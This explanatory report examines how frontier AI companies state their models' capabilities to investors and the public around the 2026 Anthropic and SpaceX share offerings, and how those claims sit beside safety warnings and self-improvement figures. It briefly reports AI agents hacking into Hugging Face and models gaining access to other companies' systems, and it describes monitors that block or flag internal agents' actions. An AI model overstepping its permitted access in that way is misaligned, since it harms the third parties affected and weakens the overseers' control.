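# How frontier AI companies describe their systems' capabilities to investors and the public, and how this relates to their safety warnings

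## Where companies state what their AI can do, and who reads it

Frontier AI companies train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability of the time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, and several Chinese firms compete with them. All of them make capability claims to customers, investors, regulators and the general public, meaning public statements about what their AI systems can do. Some also warn, often through the same executives, that such systems could cause mass harm or escape human control.

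Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded in 2021 by researchers who left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because they doubted that it would develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, entered AI in February 2026 by merging with xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the value of the combined company at $1.25 trillion. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and have had public shareholders for many years. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling AI, so what people believe about their models directly affects what the companies are worth.

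### The channels

Companies most often make claims about what their AI can do when they release a new model. The launch post on the company's website usually includes a table of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as programming problems with automatic checks, so people can compare models on the same work. The company chooses which benchmarks to publish and usually runs them itself. Two honest testers can get different scores for the same model because the score depends partly on the harness. The harness is the software around the model during a test, including its tools, memory, prompts and number of attempts.

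Customers also test companies' claims, though more slowly. OpenAI's sales stalled in the two months after September 2026, and people familiar with the company blamed this largely on the weak debut of its model GPT-6.2, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint from the Wall Street Journal. Sales are a poor measure of a model's abilities because they also depend on prices and rivals' products, but investors still act on them. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, fell sharply after the article appeared, the German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*.

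When a company releases a major model, it also publishes a system card, which reports its tests of the model's capabilities and safety. The card covers topics that a launch post mostly leaves out, such as how much the model could help someone attack a computer network. Much of this testing serves the company's safety framework, its own written rules for which safeguards it must add when a model reaches certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

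A company's precautions can show what it thinks its AI can do. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two variants of one underlying model, and offered Mythos only to vetted organisations through programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research, Observer reported. Readers can infer from the restriction that Anthropic thinks the model is strong in those fields.

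Executives also make claims in their own names. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models. The same day Fortune published an interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported. Altman called it unacceptable to take "like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade". Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) quoted the remark at more length. In the same interview as this public safety warning, he ruled out a stock market listing that year, news that investors had been waiting for.

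Private companies announce each round of fundraising. When Anthropic (2025) raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, it wrote that it served over 300,000 business customers and that its number of large accounts, those worth more than $100,000 a year at the current rate, had grown nearly sevenfold in a year. Such announcements rely on annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. OpenAI's version adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. A product launch sometimes coincides with financial news. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, the day it announced a $65 billion round, and released Fable 5.2 in November, one day before it set a price range for its shares. Companies release models so often that these two cases do not prove the timing was planned, but both times investors had new claims about the company's models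 in front of them.

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets. Most first-time sellers use Form S-1. Its main part, the prospectus, describes the business and its accounts, and includes a "risk factors" section listing what could harm an investment. When Anthropic announced its plans, Manx Radio explained that a listed company must publish financial data it could previously keep private. Anthropic's prospectus said that abundant AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy". It also devoted dozens of pages to risks, including the possibility that people could lose control of AI.

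A company may submit a draft S-1 in confidence, and SEC staff send comments until they are satisfied with the disclosure. The company must then make the filing public at least 15 days before its roadshow, when executives and bankers present the company to large investors and collect orders. It cannot sell shares until the SEC declares the registration effective. The law also limits how a company may promote an offering in advance, which explains why the notices announcing an offering contain so little detail. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft in a few sentences that did not mention what Claude can do. Amodei's essay appeared between that draft and the public filing, and future shareholders could read all three.

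| Where the claim appears | Intended reader | Purpose | Who checks it before publication | What follows if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post with benchmark table | Customers, developers, the press | To win users for a new model | The company's own staff | Outside testers publish lower scores; customers leave |
| System card | Researchers, regulators, corporate buyers | To show what the company tested and why it released the model | The company, sometimes with outside testers it has invited | Criticism and a corrected edition; fines under some state laws |
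| Executive's essay or interview | The public, politicians, staff | To shape opinion and policy | Colleagues for an essay; a journalist for an interview | Loss of credibility; possible shareholder suits at a listed company |
| Funding announcement | Future investors, customers, recruits | To show growth and support the valuation | The company; investors examine its books in private | Investors can sue for fraud |
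| S-1 | Buyers of the shares, analysts | To disclose what the law requires and to sell the shares | Lawyers, auditors, the banks that run the sale, SEC staff | Buyers can sue the company, its directors and the banks |
| Roadshow | Fund managers | To gather orders and settle the price | The company's lawyers and the banks | Buyers can sue over false statements |

The S-1 gets by far the most scrutiny. Auditors examine the accounts, and SEC staff check whether the company has disclosed what the rules require, but neither group runs the model to see whether it does what the company claims.

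The news outlets and market researchers that readers turn to for an outside view often have financial ties to AI companies. Anthropic gives money to NPR, the American public radio network that produced the WGCU report. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, licenses its content to OpenAI. Both outlets disclosed these ties, and the Journal's article on OpenAI's sales was not flattering, so a tie does not necessarily bias the coverage. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic receives 55 per cent of what large firms spend on language models through programming interfaces.

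### The share offerings

Until June 2026 an ordinary investor could buy into frontier AI only through large companies such as Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was the first of the private AI developers to go public. On 11 June it sold 555.56 million shares at $135 each and raised $75 billion, the largest sum in any initial public offering (IPO) up to then, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX prices record US$75 billion IPO at US$135 a share* in The Straits Times. The offering valued the company at $1.77 trillion. Musk had set the share price before the roadshow, when bankers and investors normally bargain over terms. The shares closed their first day, 12 June, at $160.95, which valued the company at about $2.11 trillion, according to *SpaceX closes 1st trading day up 19%, market cap tops $2.1T* (Avcioglu, 2026). The banks later exercised an option to sell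 more shares, bringing the total raised to $86 billion. By 19 November, after rising above $200 and falling to about $108, the share price was back near $135. It is weak evidence of what investors think of xAI, because SpaceX's revenue comes largely from its satellite internet service, Starlink.

Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026, without giving a price or a number of shares (Anthropic, 2026). On 10 November it set a range of $70 to $78 a share and began its roadshow. Brad Gerstner said that his firm Altimeter Capital, an early investor, had asked for $5 billion of stock, the largest request in the firm's 20-year history. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook told The National that orders reached about six times the number of shares available (*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut*, 2026). On 18 November Anthropic priced the shares at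 $83, above its range, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT.

Anthropic initially sold 980 million shares in its public offering for $81.3 billion. It also sold $26 billion of stock at the same price in a private placement, a direct sale to chosen buyers, which brought the total to $107.3 billion. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, so one of Anthropic's main competitors in AI is also a shareholder. The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, and the offering closed on 20 November at 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026). This brought the proceeds to $93.5 billion from the public offering and $119.5 billion from the two sales together, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026).

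A company's valuation depends on which shares are counted. The fully diluted count includes existing shares plus the stock options and restricted shares that employees hold and may later turn into ordinary shares. On that count, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the $83 offer price, briefly about $2 trillion when trading opened at $111.50, and about $1.75 trillion at the first day's close of $97.17. Counting only existing shares, it was worth $1.27 trillion at the close, which implies about $1.1 trillion at the offer price.

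SpaceX's valuations of $1.77 trillion and $2.11 trillion count only existing shares. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) compared Anthropic's diluted figure with SpaceX's listing. Anthropic raised more money than SpaceX, but counting only existing shares, it was worth much less, at $1.27 trillion against $2.11 trillion after a day's trading.

The newspaper also called Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company. That is true if the term means a company whose main business is its AI models, since Google, Meta and SpaceX were already publicly traded. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price before recovering to about $121 on 3 December, which valued its existing shares at roughly $1.6 trillion. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, and it made a small operating loss in the latest quarter. Buyers at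 these prices were paying mostly for expected growth.

OpenAI was still private in early December 2026. It had announced a confidential draft S-1 on 8 June, saying "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" and adding that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. In September Altman said that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" to list because of the work still to do on safety. NPR linked the delay to an incident in the summer in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, hacked into Hugging Face, an open-source software platform. Sales growth stalled only later, so it cannot explain a decision that Altman had made public by 12 September, though it may affect what happens next. At the start of December EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the listing was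 expected in the first half of 2027. OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after interest at its September target of $1.4 trillion fell short.

With this much money depending on what people believe about AI models, three questions matter. What does a company gain by claiming that its systems are highly capable, and especially that they help build their successors? What can an outsider learn from a safety warning, when a warning about a powerful product also advertises its power? How well do the claims match measurements made by people outside the company?

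## Why investors reward the claim that AI is building AI

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, with each generation speeding up the next. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine that could outdo people at every intellectual task, including designing machines, and he expected it to set off an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls that explosion one of the promises of the AI boom. Recursive self-improvement matters to investors because a company whose models help build better models can explain why it should still be ahead of its rivals in several years. AI companies need such an explanation because of how they pay for computing.

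### Computing capacity and expected growth

Training and running large models takes many specialised chips, and AI companies contract for them years before they know how many customers they will have. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. It also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX over terms running into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Once all the SpaceX capacity is running, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, it will cost about $3.1 billion a month. That is about $37 billion a year, more than Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

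Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments vary. In late September Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, gave $518 billion. A month later the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted roughly $800 billion in the public filing, and in November The Korea Times' *Anthropic eyes $1.4 tril. IPO valuation* (2026) gave nearly $900 billion. Anthropic was signing and amending contracts during these months, which may explain part of the difference, and the totals may cover different kinds of contract. All three totals are far larger than its sales. Its revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, and its annualized revenue had reached about $81 billion by the end of October 2026. At that rate, $900 billion is about eleven years of sales.

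At the end of June, Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141.1 billion raised since its founding, according to figures in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. But it faces pressure from future bills. To pay them, it needs either much higher sales or more money from investors, who will provide it only if they expect much higher sales.

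PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40 to 50 per cent to justify its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, which for an AI company is largely computing. PitchBook estimated from data on computing that the margin was already about 44 per cent in the second quarter, but noted that no disclosure could confirm the revenue. Revenue would have to grow four- to sixfold from the October rate by 2030. Buyers in November, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, were counting on even more growth.

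### A lead that renews itself

A lead in AI does not last long on its own. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, so it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Many of its large clients have no long-term contract and can cut their spending, and two unnamed customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow for the company. Mowshowitz attributes the slow growth partly to customers disliking several Claude models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive.

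If rivals can match the best model within months, the profits from having it also last only months. A company could keep its lead for longer if its best model sped up its own research, because it would finish the next model sooner, and that model would speed up research again. By the time a rival copied one model, the company would be about to replace it. Investors would pay far more for such a lead, because they could expect it to last past the point when the company's computing bills are due.

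The programmer Simon Willison quoted a speaker, apparently from Anthropic, who gave a more detailed version of the argument based on "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a company get more out of the same chips. With a fourfold multiplier, 100 units of computing can train a model that would have needed 400. Multipliers stack, so two fourfold discoveries would let 100 units do the work of 1,600. The speaker called this an advantage "that's hard to replicate" and expected that Claude would one day find multipliers "entirely by itself", at an increasing rate. By this argument, self-improvement also makes the computing commitments look safer, because each chip Anthropic rents would do more work than the same chip would for a rival. Anthropic listed a more than fourfold gain in compute efficiency among the third-quarter financial highlights on its website for the share offering. Investors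 cannot tell from that figure alone how much of the gain came from Claude.

An invented example shows how little investors have to believe for the claim to pay. Suppose that a company is worth $300 billion if AI never improves itself, and $3,000 billion if AI does and this company leads. Investors who give the second outcome a 10 per cent chance will value the company at

0.9 × $300 billion + 0.1 × $3,000 billion = $570 billion.

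If they give it a 20 per cent chance, the value is

0.8 × $300 billion + 0.2 × $3,000 billion = $840 billion.

Each percentage point that investors add to their estimate of the chance of self-improvement raises the company's value by $27 billion. Moving that estimate from 10 to 20 per cent adds $270 billion, almost as much as the ordinary business is worth, even though investors would still think self-improvement unlikely. Nobody outside the company can reliably tell a 10 per cent chance from a 20 per cent one.

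The $3,000 billion in the example assumes that this company leads. If several rivals reach self-improvement together, competition will pass much of the gain to customers. Governments might also take control of the technology and leave shareholders with nothing. If the chance of that is one in three, the $3,000 billion falls to $2,000 billion, and an investor who gives the claim a 10 per cent chance of being true would value the company at $470 billion instead of $570 billion. Harm to people outside the company lowers the price only if laws or lawsuits make the company pay for it, since shareholders cannot lose more than they invested.

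Some researchers doubt that an AI company's lead renews itself. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that some sceptics attribute Anthropic's recent progress to its spending on computing, which is growing even faster than its models' abilities. If they are right, any rival with enough money can buy the same progress, and investors should not pay extra for self-improvement. Some of the evidence that could settle the matter is secret. Anthropic commissioned a study of its research speed from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and then removed the evidence METR had found most useful from the public version. According to Salvaggio, the reason given was that this evidence might help competitors develop similar techniques. That is a sensible precaution for a company with methods worth copying, but investors have to take part of the claim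 on trust.

### What the companies tell investors

Anthropic published its fullest public account of self-improvement, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's *When AI builds itself*, on 4 June 2026, three days after announcing its confidential draft S-1. The essay divides the company's history into stages. Engineers first wrote code by hand, then pasted in snippets from chatbots. Later came agents that could edit whole files, and then agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, called "Closing the loop" and dated "20XX?", agents could build and train models themselves. Each Claude could then build the next with no human involved, as Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported. Favaro and Clark wrote that this had not happened yet, but that Claude already wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted. Fortune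 (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause in AI development just as it prepared to go public.

Anthropic's prospectus makes the same idea part of the case for buying shares. The business section of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that each version of Claude helps build the next and that using Claude inside the company strengthens its "leadership position". Mowshowitz, a critic who worries about AI risk, read the filing closely and concluded that closing the loop is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If his summary is accurate, the filing goes further than the June essay. Favaro and Clark described a closed loop as something that might happen and that institutions should prepare for, whereas the filing would be telling shareholders that Anthropic's business depends on it.

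Anthropic also lists self-improvement as a risk. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned that models could pass their flaws on to the models they help build, and that these flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate". New models might also arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wants shareholders to pay for "a race to more autonomous AI" even though it admits its safety work may not keep up.

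Amodei has tried to reconcile the two positions with a comparison to driving. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that on the first day of trading he told CNBC the pace of AI progress was like going from 60 miles an hour to 200. The article attributes the speed largely to models helping to build their successors. Amodei said Anthropic could drive at 200 but might choose 90 and use the surplus to build the model "in the right way". This can reassure shareholders, because a company that holds back keeps the ability to go faster. Mowshowitz adds that the filing commits Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators but makes the rest of the slowdown conditional on the whole industry joining in.

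Mint reports that Anthropic's prospectus also effectively put the company's potential market at $40 trillion, the estimated economic value of the work that "knowledge workers" did worldwide in 2025. An AI company could earn a large share of that only if its models became able to do most kinds of office work. Faster improvement in the models makes that easier to imagine, but the estimate measures the work people do now and includes no forecast of what models will be able to do.

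SpaceX cited a similar figure in its own offering, a market of $28.5 trillion, but its AI business was weaker. The company lost $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported that the unit containing xAI and the social network X took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, and concluded that the offering depended far more on expected growth than on the current business. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Requires a Leap of Faith in AI, Musk and Mars* (2026) summed up the strategy as spending money to make money, with the heaviest spending on space and AI.

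SpaceX has since found another way to earn money from AI, through payments from Anthropic. At full capacity, these would come to about $9.3 billion a quarter, eleven times what SpaceX's AI unit took in at the start of the year. SpaceX's shareholders therefore have a stake in Anthropic's growth even if Grok falls behind. Google's shareholders also have a stake, because Google supplies Anthropic with computing and owns some of its shares. Google and Meta have less need than Anthropic or OpenAI to sell investors on self-improvement, since advertising already pays for much of their AI spending.

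OpenAI has publicly set a target, visible to investors, of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A dated target is easier to check than a general promise, and OpenAI will look bad if it misses it. The timing still favours the company, because if it goes public in the first half of 2027, as reports suggest, its first public shareholders will have bought shares many months before anyone knows whether it met the target. Axios reports that in December 2025 OpenAI also called AI self-improvement potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it.

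Start-ups founded to pursue self-improvement show more clearly how much investors will pay for the idea, because they have no product like ChatGPT or Claude for investors to value as well. Recursive Superintelligence, which wants to build a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs", raised $650 million, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. Inherent, which has a similar goal, raised $50 million, and Ricursive raised $300 million for AI tools that design AI chips. The three raised $1 billion in total, less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic raised in November. Investors are willing to fund self-improvement alone, but so far they have put much more money into companies that already have customers.

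Anthropic's share price cannot show how much of the company's value comes from the claim that AI is building AI. Revenue had grown more than twelvefold in a year, which alone could persuade many buyers. The Korea Times reports that investors had earlier discussed a valuation of up to $2 trillion, but lowered their expectations because of the company's spending commitments and volatile AI stocks. The valuation swung by half a trillion dollars in the first two days of trading, and Roberts, in *The Mighty ANThropic Goes Public*, found no explanation except changes in investors' enthusiasm. In the invented example, the chance of self-improvement would have to change by about 18 percentage points to produce a swing that large. Investors do not revise a considered estimate that far in two days without news, so the market price is a poor guide to what they think the chance is.

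### Recruits, customers and governments

The claim also helps with hiring. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic described skilled researchers as scarce and said that safety research competes with model development for them. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research soon has a good reason to join a company that seems close to achieving this. But some of the people it attracts join because they fear that outcome. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned investors that employees who joined for its safety mission could lose trust in management if the company fell short. The Los Angeles Times reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

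Customers who build software around one company's model want to know that it will keep up with the competition, and a model that helps improve its successor reassures them. But a bank or hospital also wants its software to behave the same next month as it does today, and rapid change makes that harder. Anthropic's own warnings give such customers reason to worry about flaws passed from one model to the next and, as CBS News reports, about models that take actions the user never intended, such as gaining access to other companies' systems.

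Governments are the riskiest audience. A company that appears close to a historic technology can expect ministers and officials to listen to it, but they may also decide to regulate it. *Iron Makes Iron* supports laws that keep humans in control of AI development, but argues that fear of runaway self-improvement could lead to policies that treat any use of AI in AI research as suspect and block progress in fields such as biomedicine. Public opinion matters too. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* observed that AI companies had backed away from talk of replacing people once it became "a political headache".

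These pressures may explain why Anthropic's filing sounds more restrained than some of its executives. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down the danger to sound as much like a normal business as possible. Executives also have to account for actual results. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2026 that progress had been slower than he had hoped. Such an admission does less harm to Meta than it would to a company about to sell its first shares on the strength of its models, but it shows that executives do not always follow the incentive to promise rapid progress.

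### Whether the companies believe it

The simplest explanation for these companies' claims about self-improvement is that they believe them. Amodei was predicting very fast progress well before the share offering. In 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at $61 billion, he called himself "one of the most bullish about AI capabilities improving very fast" in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. He said he had grown more outspoken because powerful systems were getting closer. Siegler (2026), in *What if Anthropic is Right?*, notes that many people now see nearly all of Anthropic's positions as self-serving, and asks what would follow if the company were correct.

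The Constellation Research analyst saw "marketing gold" in Anthropic's essays on big ideas. He agreed with most of the warning about AI that builds itself, but objected that nobody quite understands how that process would work. A statement can be both good marketing and sincere, and investors reward a sincere statement equally whether it is right or wrong.

The funding process also favours people who expect AI to improve itself. They are more likely to start a company for that purpose, to ask for enormous sums, and to be convincing when they ask. Investors then give the most money to the founders with the highest expectations. The best-funded companies can end up with leaders who are unusually confident about self-improvement, even if all of them are honest. Their confidence is therefore weak evidence that it will happen.

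Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of what it believes than speeches. Anthropic says that it limited the release of Mythos because of the model's cyber abilities, and it may have given up revenue by doing so. Mowshowitz (2026), who is often disappointed by the company, credits it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* with good decisions taken "at substantial cost". These choices suggest that Anthropic takes its models' dangers seriously, but not necessarily that it believes Claude will soon build its own successor. The computing contracts are a better test of that belief, because a company that expected to lose its lead would be reckless to sign them. However, they could also pay off without self-improvement if demand for ordinary AI products keeps growing.

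Amodei promised on the first day of trading that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. Shareholders will find it hard to overrule him, because a company controlled by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects a majority of the board. But if Anthropic slows its releases for safety, it will still owe its suppliers for computing capacity. If its revenue depends on new releases, it will have to cover payments on the scale of the SpaceX agreements from slower sales or from its savings.

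## What the companies' figures on AI-run research count

Companies publish statistics about their own work to show that AI is speeding up their research. Anthropic publishes by far the most, with one set in its June 2026 essay on self-improvement, another in September and a third in its share prospectus. Nearly all of these figures measure activity, such as lines of code or the number of AI agents running. They don't directly measure how much sooner the next model will be ready, which an investor paying for a lead over rivals needs to know.

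### The share of code that AI writes

In October 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. Google later put the share at 50 per cent and then at 75 per cent. Anthropic said in its June essay that its own share was more than 80 per cent in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when it released an early version of Claude Code, its programming agent. By September 2026 the share was above 90 per cent, according to the amended prospectus that Business Standard reported on.

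These percentages measure different things. Google counts new code that a model generated and an engineer accepted, which can include a line the engineer began typing and the software finished. Anthropic counts lines its staff merged into production (the code the company runs) that its records trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders had already publicly quoted 90 per cent or more, but that estimate included scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80 per cent figure cautious because its tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining lines include code generated by ordinary software. The September figure refers to "contributions", which could mean lines or whole changes, so part of the rise from 80 to 90 per cent may come from a change of unit.

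A share also doesn't show volume. If a programmer writes 100 lines a day and an AI system adds another 900, the AI share is 90 per cent, although the programmer types as much as before and may have little use for the extra lines. Some people at Anthropic have stopped writing code, including one employee quoted in the essay who had written none for about five months, but the percentage would look the same whether or not programmers had stopped.

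### Code per engineer

Anthropic's essay also reported that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and said it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write.

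The amended prospectus reported that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR writing in his own name, lists the earlier multiples as 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 in the second. If growth had continued at the average rate of those quarters, the third-quarter multiple would have been about 14.

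Part of the gap is probably real. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and its staff could hand work to many agents at once. The essay also appeared on 4 June, so its second-quarter figure left out the last weeks of a steep rise.

The two documents may also use different measures. The essay described a "typical" engineer, while the prospectus gave an average, which a few people running hundreds of agents can raise. The essay's chart divided the code by "active contributors", meaning everyone who had written any code in the previous twelve months, whereas the prospectus refers to engineers. If salespeople who write an occasional script count as contributors, they lower the chart's average.

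The prospectus figures look odd together. If "contributions" means lines, up to 10 per cent of the lines were not written by Claude. Since daily output per engineer is 45 times its 2024 level, that remainder could be as much as 4.5 times an engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Engineers who have largely stopped typing code are unlikely to type four times as much as before. The remainder more probably consists of automatically generated code and lines by Claude that the tracing missed, or the two figures count different things.

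Anthropic's workforce also grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If the number of engineers grew at the same rate, the company now adds well over 200 times as much code a day as it did in 2024. Nobody at Anthropic claims that its models improve 200 times faster, so most of the extra code must contribute far less to progress than the code people wrote by hand in 2024.

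### Internal use at list prices

In the prospectus, Anthropic also values its staff's use of Claude at the prices it charges customers. From April 2026, the monthly total exceeded its personnel expenses. Business Standard reports that this value grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

Anthropic valued its use of Claude at list prices, which include a profit margin, so the use cost the company less than the figure suggests. If the margin was near the 44 per cent that PitchBook estimated for the second quarter, the direct cost was a little over half the list price. The personnel expenses leave out pay in shares, which is a large part of what AI researchers earn. Both choices bring forward the month in which the figure for Claude use passes the figure for personnel. The total for Claude use also covers the whole company, including sales and operations, so it doesn't show how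 much of the use went into research.

Growing 250-fold in eight months means doubling about every month. If the pace was steady, use in September was worth about thirty times as much as in April. But the figure measures what goes into the work rather than its results. A team that runs ten agents on a problem and discards nine of the answers uses ten times as much Claude as a team that runs one. Anthropic can also be generous with internal use because it makes Claude itself, though that use takes up chips that could otherwise serve customers or train models.

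Anthropic cites business results as part of its evidence that internal use strengthens its lead. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, while headcount grew about fivefold. Revenue per employee over twelve months rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic attributes the faster growth in revenue partly to its teams' use of Claude. But a software company can sell the same product to more customers without hiring in proportion, so revenue per employee would have risen steeply even if nobody at Anthropic had used Claude.

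### The share of research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The rating scale comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, and runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large pieces of work under close human direction, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. At AL4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. A system at AL5 would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then build, test and deploy a solution by itself, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

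Claude reached AL4 for 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. A model at AL4 receives its goal from a human, so "leads" on this scale is closer to working independently than to leading research in the ordinary sense, which includes choosing what to study.

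According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 model-development tasks drawn from its July work records, including Slack messages. It sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 nodes, of which 378 were the most detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

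This method is more informative than counting lines of code because it covers work other than programming. Its main weakness is that Claude both provides the evidence and judges it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across the industry. A panel of outside researchers could check whether the Claude judge is too generous by re-rating a sample of the tasks from the same records.

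The figure of 26 per cent of "the work" would be hard to interpret even if every rating were correct, because tasks differ enormously in length and importance, and work records probably miss thinking that nobody writes down. The scale also has steps, so a small improvement in Claude can produce a large jump in the percentage. If Claude needed close direction on hundreds of kinds of task in February and slightly less in August, many of them would move from AL3 to AL4 over those months. Epoch AI proposed a standard list of AI research tasks for such measurements, but warned that the list alone would not be enough to monitor progress towards automation.

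Anthropic also reported with the index that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and a monitoring system that checks actions before they happen blocked more than 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing used for AI research, and about 12 per cent of the part used for research carried out by AI. Reuters notes that Anthropic called these shares conservative, because it classed computing that equally served safety and capability as capability work.

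### Tests and staff polls

Anthropic's essay reported several tests of Claude's research skills. In one, which the company repeats with every new model, Claude must speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, and the code must still pass the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

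Claude's 52-fold speed-up is measured against the starting code, so it depends on how inefficient that code was. Anthropic says in a footnote that readers should not treat it as a real-world training speed-up, and recommends comparing models with each other instead. That comparison shows a large improvement within a year at well-defined work. But Anthropic fixed the goal and the score in advance, and choosing those is one of the parts of research that Claude does worst.

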